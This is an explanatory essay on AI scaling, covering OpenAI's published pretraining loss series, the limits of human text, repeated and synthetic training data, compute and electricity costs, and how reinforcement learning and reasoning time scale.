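Between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, the probability of the correct token rose by a factor of about 1.16 on average. These factors multiply over a passage, so the later model assigns a 100-token passage about 3.3 million times the probability that GPT-4 did (e to the power of 15). That figure is large partly because of the length chosen, and for a 200-token passage it would be about ten trillion. The same improvement in prediction makes the compressed file only 16% smaller. None of these numbers measures how much more useful the model became.

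The last row of the table is a forecast that Pachocki extrapolated from recent progress, and he doesn't know what the new abilities will be. There is no known reason why anything special should happen at a loss of 0.693, where a model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as about a coin toss.

### Three flat years and a steep fall

On OpenAI's chart, Zvi sees the loss staying flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The one exception is GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3 and was far lower by GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased internal model has a lower loss still. If GPT-5.2's loss was still near 0.91, OpenAI reduced the loss by about 0.15 in roughly a year, almost twice the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

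The flat part fits the plateau reports of late 2024 and Sutskever's statement, at least for the models that OpenAI later sold. But a permanent limit of next-token prediction would also have applied in 2026, because OpenAI was still training its base models that way. The fall in prediction error in 2026 is therefore strong evidence against a lasting plateau, if the measurements are sound.

Raschka takes the series as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued and had merely become boring compared with reinforcement learning. His claim fits 2026 better than the three years before it. Defending it for the whole period requires explaining why the loss stayed flat for so long.

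### What the companies were building in the flat years

GPT-4.5 is the best clue because it was the one model in those years for which OpenAI greatly scaled up pretraining, and its loss fell. Zvi puts that loss at about the same level as that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. So OpenAI could already reach a lower loss in early 2025 by building a larger model, but it didn't base its next main products on one.

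The cost of running large models is a likely reason. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, reports that Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, its largest model, and $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic said the cheaper model did better on several benchmarks. Google said its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro performed about as well as its earlier, larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If a company uses better methods to match an old loss with a smaller model, the loss on a chart like OpenAI's stays flat, even though customers pay much less for the same quality.

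OpenAI researcher Łukasz Kaiser gave a similar explanation in a November 2025 interview, before the loss fell. He co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. *The Open Road* (2025), a blog post, reproduces someone else's summary of the interview. According to the summary, Kaiser said that more pretraining still improved models, but that ChatGPT's success had diverted chips from training to serving users, and OpenAI had turned to smaller models that could do the same work. He expected more chips and a return to very large models in 2026. This account is second-hand and loosely worded, but the loss did fall in 2026. Kaiser also reportedly placed pretraining at the top of an S-curve, where little improvement would be left, which fits the later results badly.

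Anthropic may have made a similar choice. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule, and many readers took this as a sign that scaling had failed. SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip industry, claimed that Anthropic had finished the model and that it had improved as much as its scale should allow. According to the firm, Anthropic used Opus to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help grade Sonnet's answers, because selling Sonnet made more sense.

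*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* very roughly estimates that the largest practical models had 2 trillion parameters in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026. If that is right, a return to scaling up model size could explain much of the fall in OpenAI's loss. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI credits the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to AI systems automating its work. Because this explanation groups research with computing power, it doesn't show how much the extra scale contributed.

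### Time instead of compute

OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute. The fall of 0.15 would be a very good return on pretraining if it took ten times GPT-4's compute and a much worse one if it took a thousand times, but the chart against dates would look the same in both cases.

Without the compute figures, outsiders also can't tell whether the models did better or worse than a scaling law predicted. They can't use DeepMind's constants to work it out either. By the corrected DeepMind formula, a model with GPT-4's estimated compute, divided well between size and data, would have only about 0.08 of reducible loss left. OpenAI then lowered its loss by 0.15, nearly twice that amount. This doesn't refute the scaling law, because DeepMind fitted those constants to different text, a different tokenizer and the training methods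 of 2022. To allow a proper comparison, OpenAI would need to publish a curve fitted to its own smaller models, along with the predictions it made from that curve before each large run.

### Could the shape of the curve be an artifact?

Zvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. With GPT-4o, OpenAI moved from a list of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000. A longer list contains longer tokens, so the same code becomes fewer tokens, and each one is harder to predict. If the new list cut the number of tokens by 5%, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, and a newer model scoring 0.91 would be predicting the code 5% better than GPT-4 did.

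An uncorrected switch would therefore have hidden some progress during the flat years. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI later moved to a list with shorter tokens.

Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Zvi doubts this but accepts that it's possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the shape. Every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would affect all of them, and chance would be unlikely to leave the scores flat for three years and then lower them repeatedly.

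A more serious worry is that newer models may have improved specifically at predicting code. Companies have worked hard on coding agents, and Raschka expects that some of the gains from pretraining may come from adjusting how much code the training text contains. A model trained on more code could get a lower loss on OpenAI's snapshot without predicting text about history or medicine any better. The snapshot's date also matters, because code written in 2025 may use software tools that didn't exist when OpenAI collected GPT-4's training text. That would give later models an advantage unrelated to how well they learn.

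*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) criticises reporting a single perplexity for a large body of held-out text, because such text mixes many kinds of language and an average can hide differences between them. Its benchmark measures how well models predict 546 kinds of English text and code. OpenAI's snapshot has the opposite problem, because it covers only one company's code. OpenAI could check whether this matters by publishing the same models' losses on prose, mathematics and other people's programs. If those losses also stayed flat until late 2025 and then fell, a shift towards code couldn't explain the pattern.

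### How close is the floor?

Nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, and how much progress models have made depends heavily on what we assume it is. If it's 0.3, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of the reducible loss. If it's 0.65, the same step removed 58%, and a model at 0.68 would be close to the best possible. Pachocki's forecast of new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 assumes that models can get that low.

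He also expects progress in loss to look slower near the floor, while smaller gains there bring larger leaps in intelligence, according to Mint. This could be true, because as a model learns the common patterns, its remaining errors may increasingly be ones that take real understanding to avoid. But the claim is hard to test without an independent estimate of the floor. If the loss levelled off in 2027, the chart would fit both a claim by Pachocki that the models were nearing perfection and a claim by Marcus that pretraining had stalled.

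### What a lower loss bought

Pachocki's main evidence that the loss matters comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year. He writes that after OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began producing groundbreaking results, and solutions to long-standing questions appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

Zvi believes the account but doesn't think it shows that the lower loss caused the results. OpenAI was improving everything at once, including reinforcement learning and the time its models spend reasoning, so a single upgrade can't show how much of the improvement came from the base model. A controlled comparison would apply the same post-training to an old base model and a new one, then give both the same unsolved problems.

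Pachocki extrapolates from this episode to AI research. He thinks simple ideas for better pretraining may have gone unnoticed for years, and that AI systems could find a great many of them as soon as 2027. Boaz Barak, also at OpenAI, describes the result as a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss and the better models then produce more clever ideas. If this happened, the loss could fall quickly without much more compute. But success in mathematics is only modest evidence for Pachocki's forecast, because testing an idea about pretraining requires training runs, sometimes large ones, while a mathematician can often check a proof just by reading it.

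On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in that period outside GPT-4.5, so most of the gain must have come from something other than better prediction by the base model, chiefly reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The index rose another 17 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024. Progress on the index therefore sped up only slightly, if at all, during the steep fall in loss.

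This has at least two possible explanations. The gains from post-training may have been shrinking while better base models made up the difference, or the loss on OpenAI's code may be only loosely related to what the index measures. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these, but they make it risky to read the steep curve as a sudden acceleration in overall ability.

A low loss also doesn't make a model the best product, as the poor reception of GPT-6.2 Astra showed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a tester who had asked that model to make a new level for a video game. Two hours later, the model had stopped to ask which of two obscurely named video files another part of its process should write to. Google DeepMind researchers have also said that a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model's writing is accurate, according to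 PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

### Figures from other companies

A second developer, Microsoft, also built a base model that predicted OpenAI's test code much better than GPT-4 did. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported with OpenAI's permission that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on that code. He said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, another of OpenAI's 2026 models. The two companies' numbers are directly comparable because MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer. Microsoft used the same test, so its result doesn't show whether the improvement extends beyond code.

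Comparisons with most other companies would need a different unit. Suleyman suggests bits per byte, which divides the total number of bits a model needs to encode a text by the number of bytes in the original file:

bits per byte = (loss / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes)

Cutting the file into longer tokens raises the loss per token but lowers the number of tokens, so the loss per byte doesn't depend directly on the tokenizer. MAI-2's loss of 0.819 nats per token is 1.18 bits per token. If a token of code averaged four bytes, that would be about 0.30 bits per byte. To compare their models, the companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on, and Suleyman says Microsoft's access to OpenAI's dataset is a special case.

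Pachocki wants comparable figures because he proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He hasn't named a first limit, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is not one. A researcher at METR, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity a better basis for limits than compute, because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. A cap on compute would miss those gains. Pachocki accepts that a cap on loss would miss gains from reasoning, and proposes using other measurements as well.

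Zvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own series. He noted that Anthropic prefers tests of capability and might face legal risks, since it had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. He argued that the figures needn't be comparable between companies at first, because the change from one model to the next within each company would already be informative. The figures would also help explain OpenAI's plateau. If Anthropic's and Google's losses fell steadily through 2024 and 2025, the plateau came from OpenAI's own choices and its shortage of chips. If their losses were flat too, the companies probably shared an obstacle, such as a lack of good training text.

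## How much data and compute is left to add

A shortage of good text would explain a plateau at several companies at once, and the shortage would get worse as training runs grew. Companies could also run short of money, chips and electricity, but they can get more of those, while they can't buy another internet's worth of text.

### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much public text people have written. The 2024 revision starts with Google's index, estimated at about 250 billion web pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index would contain about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the estimate to 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

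Much of this text is junk, and they estimate developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without making models noticeably worse. But a model can train on the same text more than once, which they count as multiplying the stock by three to five. Keeping a quarter of the text and counting it three times gives about 380 trillion tokens, close to the 400 trillion in their forecast.

The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the full stock of 400 trillion in a little over four years. The paper's median estimate is that developers will use up the stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. A model trained on all of it in the proportions DeepMind recommends would have 20 trillion parameters and take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations to train, about 2,500 times the common estimate for GPT-4. If developers use five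 times as many tokens per parameter to make a smaller model that is cheaper to run, they will run out of text about a year earlier.

Because demand for training data grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimated stock of text would only slightly change the date it runs out. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social networks could bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but using all of that text would delay the shortage by only a year and a half and violate the privacy of the people who wrote it. Hiring writers wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

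Forecasts like this have been too early before. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier version of the forecast, which predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, so the supply of good text was larger than it had seemed. But if leading models already train on as much as hundreds of trillions of tokens, as Dwarkesh says, some companies could now be close to the limit.

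### Peak data

In a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, Sutskever argued that the field had already reached the limit, which he called "peak data". He compared data to fossil fuel and said that computing power kept growing while data did not, because there is only one internet. He concluded that pretraining as people knew it would end, and suggested agents, synthetic data and more computation when models are used as possible successors.

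His premise is roughly right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites Common Crawl's statistics as showing that web text grows roughly linearly, while training compute grows exponentially. If these trends continue, text must eventually become the scarcer of the two. His conclusion also assumes that developers can't get much more out of the text they have. Amodei was less worried in 2023. Villalobos and colleagues report that he put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10%, and they also expect companies to find a way around the shortage.

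The comparison with fuel is weakest on this point, since coal burns only once and a model can read the same page again.

### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what a second or a tenth reading is worth. A full pass through the training text is an epoch. They replaced the number of tokens in DeepMind's formula with an effective number, D′:

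D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, so four epochs means three repeats. R* is a constant, fitted at about 15, that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. With that value, four epochs are worth 3.7 times as much as one, close to the 4 times that fresh text would give. Sixteen epochs are worth about 10.5 times as much as one, and no number of epochs can be worth more than about 16 times as much.

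In their largest comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens for four passes, or epochs. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Training for up to four epochs became a rule of thumb, and Villalobos and colleagues rely on this research to count each token several times in their forecast.

The formula allows repetition to become useless but never harmful, and in practice it can be harmful. A model that sees the same text too often memorises it and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore counted repeated tokens at full value and added a separate penalty to the loss. In its simplest version the penalty is

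P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with each repeat, and it grows faster if the model is large for the amount of unique text. A more detailed version, in which each repeat does more damage than the last, fitted the results better.

Muennighoff and colleagues recommend spending extra compute mostly on more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs. Lovelace's team compared the two laws by training a model based on each, using 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The model based on Muennighoff's law had 950 million parameters, trained for seven epochs, and reached a perplexity of 19.3. The model based on Lovelace's law had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three epochs, and reached 17.7.

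Better training can also reduce the damage. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, which discourages memorising. Setting it to ten times its usual strength cut the penalty by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second training task, predicting the next token with some earlier tokens hidden at random. They estimate that adding this task to strong weight decay helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

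### Does repetition still work for the largest models?

Repeated text may help larger models less, which is a worse problem for the leading companies. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) keeps Muennighoff's formula but lets R* depend on model size and the amount of unique text per parameter. The table shows how much fresh text would be as useful as several readings of the same text, as a multiple of that text's length. The last two columns use Qin and colleagues' fitted formula at 20 unique tokens per parameter.

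| Epochs | Muennighoff and colleagues, any size | Qin and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Qin and colleagues, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.79 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 16 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

By this formula, a 70-billion-parameter model gets almost nothing from a third reading. But Qin and colleagues trained no model larger than 600 million parameters, so the last column extends their formula more than a hundredfold, and the old scaling law of 2020 failed in just this kind of extrapolation. The 8.7-billion-parameter run, in which four epochs did almost no harm, also suggests that the formula may be too pessimistic. (That model had only about five unique tokens per parameter, which makes repetition more useful.)

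Theory doesn't settle how useful repeated data is. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan et al. (2026) prove that for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, the number of useful epochs grows with the size of the dataset and also depends on the distribution of the data. Qin and colleagues, however, find that repeats help less when unique text is plentiful.

Repeating only part of the training text can also make a model worse. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found that repeating a moderately sized subset many times did more harm than repeating a large subset a few times or a small one very often. Companies that repeat their best material more than other text have to avoid that middle range.

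If repeating training data did not help the largest models, the effective stock of data would be about a third of the forecast. With demand for data growing 2.4-fold a year, the shortage would come about fifteen months sooner.

Evidence also suggests that models don't learn everything their training text could teach them. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, trained models and then let them look up passages from the same training text while answering questions. On MMLU, this improved scores as much as an almost fivefold increase in training compute, on average. The benefit fell to 2.9-fold for the largest model, whose score rose from 76% to 82%. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation used to process the passages. Even so, a training method that extracted more from each page could partly substitute for new text.

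### When models learn from models

Companies can also have models write new training text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Researchers disagree about whether such text is useful, and the best-known evidence against it is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024).

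They started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. The model then wrote a continuation of each 64-token block of the articles, and these continuations became the training text for the next generation. When none of the original text was kept, perplexity rose by roughly 20 to 28 points over the generations. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also got a random 10% of the original text, the harm was minor.

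The cause is partly statistical. If a word is expected to appear about once in a sample of text, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all, and a model trained only on that sample can't learn it. Nor can the next model, trained on the first model's output. Rare words and facts vanish first, and the text grows more uniform. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that for simple word distributions, the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Common knowledge would therefore last for many generations. Facts that appear only once are most at risk, and they are also the ones models are most likely to get wrong to begin with.

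This experiment assumes that each generation's text replaces the previous generation's, but old web pages don't disappear when a chatbot writes new ones. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The loss rose with every generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old.

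They also proved a version of this for linear models. If each generation's text replaces the earlier data, each generation adds one unit of error, so ten generations add ten units. If the data accumulates instead, the tenth model's text is only a tenth of the total and adds only a hundredth of a unit. The total error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which stays below 1.65 units however many generations follow.

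GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in this experiment, so it didn't directly test the loss of human text. Image models in the same study still got slightly worse when data accumulated. But the main point stands, because companies have no reason to throw away their old archives. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) adds that researchers have barely studied the case closest to the real web, where several companies' models learn from one another.

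### Can synthetic text add anything?

Avoiding model collapse shows only that synthetic text does no great harm. To make up for a shortage of data, synthetic text has to teach a model something it wouldn't learn from another training pass over the original text.

*It's All Training* (2026), from a group led by the French company Pleias, reports that it can. The researchers took passages totaling about 80 million tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and used models to turn them into nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. They then trained a 600-million-parameter model only on this synthetic data. At equal compute, it beat two otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open questions. Those two models had also received some extra training in answering questions, so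 format alone doesn't explain the advantage. The synthetic model did poorly on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which is unsurprising because it had seen so little of the web.

The thousandfold expansion relied on a much stronger model, whose output had taught the models that wrote the text how to do so. Part of what the small model learned therefore came from the stronger model. A company training the best model in the world has no stronger one to learn from, so the same method may not end its data shortage.

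Qin and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model paraphrased web pages. This helped small models, but they project that it would not help models with 7 billion or more parameters. Their paraphrasing model was weak, so a stronger one might do better.

Synthetic data is most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers and so supply information the model didn't have. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, learned entirely from games against itself. Villalobos and colleagues consider synthetic data one of the most promising ways around the data shortage, but say it's unclear whether its success in these fields will carry over to ordinary language, where nothing can check an answer as reliably.

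### How much better data has already helped

Developers have improved their training text as well as adding to it, and the improvement may have mattered more than their changes to the models. To compare the two, researchers in a September 2026 experiment took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on every combination of recipe and text, then calculated how much less compute was needed with the newer recipes and the newer text to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests.

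With 10¹⁹ operations of training, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. The oldest dataset had about 9 billion tokens, taken from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest came from a much larger crawl of the web, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44, but the 2025 recipe and data together were only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair.

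GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as these models, which probably makes the comparison favour data over model design. A small model has little capacity, so removing junk from its training data helps it a great deal. Many changes to model design keep very large training runs from breaking down, which is not a problem for small runs. The tests were also mostly multiple-choice questions in English, and modern filters select the kind of web page that helps with these.

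There is some support at a larger scale. *DataComp-LM*, a 2024 project on choosing training text, produced a model that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on an average of 53 language tasks, using 6.6 times less compute. Training it still took about 10²³ operations, ten thousand times more than in the small experiment. But this is one comparison between two models, and it doesn't separate the effect of data from that of model design.

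If most of the improvement came from data, pretraining may be harder to keep improving than the scaling laws suggest. Most of the collections in the experiment were different selections from the same crawl of the web, and selecting from a fixed stock can only help so much. The experiment didn't include synthetic text, which is now the main candidate for continuing the trend.

### Chips and electricity

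Training compute has grown about fourfold a year. If it kept growing at that rate from GPT-4 in March 2023, it would reach 5 × 10²⁸ operations, the point at which public text runs out, in late 2028. Villalobos and colleagues arrived at the same year by counting tokens.

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether this growth could last until 2030. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by then. Electricity and chip manufacturing looked like the tightest limits. Data looked less limiting, partly because the study counted images, video and audio as well as text. Even if such a run is feasible, developers may not choose to pay for it, since it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

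Doing 10²⁷ operations in three months takes roughly 400,000 H100 chips. Each draws up to 700 watts, so together they draw up to 280 megawatts, not counting cooling. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in the same time would take 80 million H100s and 56 gigawatts, the output of more than 50 large nuclear reactors. If chips in 2030 did four times as much work for the same power, and the run lasted six months, it would need 10 million chips and 7 gigawatts, which is still as much as several large power stations produce.

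Factories can increase chip output within a few years, although advanced packaging and high-speed memory have been in short supply. Villalobos and colleagues note that new transmission lines, by contrast, often take many years to build, and that American grids were already struggling to supply data centres in 2024. Companies can spread a training run over several sites to draw on more than one part of the grid, but the sites then have to exchange very large amounts of data.

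As far as outsiders can tell, the largest training runs so far have roughly matched Epoch's projection. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would have reached about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. That falls between the low and high estimates for Grok 4, so the model could have been well behind the trend or slightly ahead. GPT-5, which had a smaller pretraining run, was behind it. Even if runs of the projected size are physically possible in 2030, companies may not think they are worth buying.

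### Spending and revenue

In 2024 OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion and reportedly lost about $5 billion. That year Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $200 billion on capital investments, much of it on data centres. Revenue and investment have both risen steeply since, but they are hard to compare because the investment also pays for ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. AI companies also rent many of these data centres, so one company's investment becomes another's running cost.

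A cluster also costs far more than a single training run. At about $30,000 each, 400,000 H100s cost $12 billion. If they last four years, a three-month run uses up a sixteenth of that, or $750 million, plus electricity and staff. On the assumptions above, and at the same price per chip, the cluster for 2 × 10²⁹ operations would cost $300 billion, and a six-month run would use up nearly $40 billion of that. If the model disappointed, the cluster's owner would lose the cost of the run but could still use the chips to serve customers. Heavy investment in data centres is therefore weak evidence that companies expect more pretraining to be worth its cost.

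Rising revenue is weak evidence too, because it comes from models that have already been trained. A company might spend $1 billion on a model, earn $3 billion from it after the cost of serving users, and then spend $10 billion on the next one. If the second model earned twice as much as the first, it would still lose $4 billion. To judge the second run, the company would have to know how much it would have earned without it, for instance by giving the old base model better post-training, and revenue figures don't show that. Sales can also grow because more people have heard of the product, or because reinforcement learning has made it better at programming.

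Developing a new model costs more than its final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to serving users or to the final training of the models it released.

If rivals catch up within months and compete on price, a developer may never recover the cost of a $40 billion run, even if the model is much better than the last one. Each company still has a reason to pay for the run, because a company that stops spending may lose its existing customers to competitors. The spending can therefore be rational for every company even if the industry as a whole earns a poor return.

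## Scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time

A company that is short of human text can still spend more compute on reinforcement learning, which needs problems with checkable answers rather than new text. The company can also let the finished model reason for longer. From late 2024, AI companies scaled up both reinforcement learning and reasoning time.

### How a reasoning model is made

Developers make a reasoning model by applying reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers. In each attempt, the model writes a chain of thought and then an answer. The program scores only the answer, giving one point if it is correct and none if it is wrong.

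How strongly training reinforces or discourages an attempt depends on the results of the other attempts at the same problem. GRPO, a widely used method, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, it scores 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

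Nobody grades the individual steps, but if attempts in which the model rechecks its work succeed more often, rechecking becomes more common. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, describes the model learning to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when one isn't working.

Longer reasoning gives a model room for these habits. It also lets the model spread a long calculation over many tokens, writing down intermediate results to use later. In the addition test by Sinha and colleagues, for example, models that reasoned before answering could add far longer lists.

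### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. On that year's AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

OpenAI also plotted o1's accuracy on the exam against the compute used for reinforcement learning and, separately, against the compute used for answering. With compute on a logarithmic scale, both plots were close to a straight line, so each doubling of compute added about the same number of percentage points.

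More attempts helped in programming too. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the same conditions as the human contestants, including a limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. But on some ordinary writing tasks, human judges didn't prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o.

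### A curve with a ceiling

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders had to measure the returns for themselves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe what they call the first large systematic study, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). They found that the following formula, an S-shaped curve, fitted their results better than a power law:

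R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, R₀ is that share at the start, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1. It reaches 45% when C equals M, 57% when C is ten times M, and 59.7% when C is a hundred times M. The middle of the curve looks straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so OpenAI's charts could show the middle of such a curve.

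Khatri and colleagues compared training methods in runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, and in the basic set-up each update used 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems. The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

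Some training choices changed the ceiling on the model's performance, while others mostly changed how fast the model approached it. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Increasing the limit on generated text from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

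Each of these ceilings applies to a particular model, recipe and set of problems, not to reinforcement learning in general. In this study, spending more compute meant going through the same 50,000 or so problems again. A developer could raise the ceiling with new problems or a better base model.

It's also hard to locate a ceiling before a run gets close to it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) fitted an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the first 200 steps of two runs. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over those steps. The runs were then extended to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the S-curve predicted.

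### Ord's estimate

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) used OpenAI's unlabelled charts to estimate how the returns from reinforcement learning compare with those from longer thinking. Ord judged that each chart covered about a hundredfold increase in compute. A hundred times more thinking raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take a hundredfold increase twice over, or 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart, covering o1 and its successor o3, was roughly consistent with this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

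Ord then compared this with pretraining. According to two earlier estimates, a hundredfold increase in training compute, about one GPT generation, improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching one GPT generation would take six tenfold increases, or a million times the compute.

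One reason for the poor return is that checking an answer provides little information. Pretraining corrects the model on every token, but in reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens and be scored only on whether the answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

The early gains still required little extra compute because companies had used so little for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as for its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute by only 9%. But once a company uses equal compute for both, as xAI's launch chart suggested it had for Grok 4, another tenfold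 increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A millionfold increase would multiply it by about 500,000, which Ord rounds up to a million. He expected that, beyond GPT-5, companies could make at most one more tenfold increase without adding much to the total.

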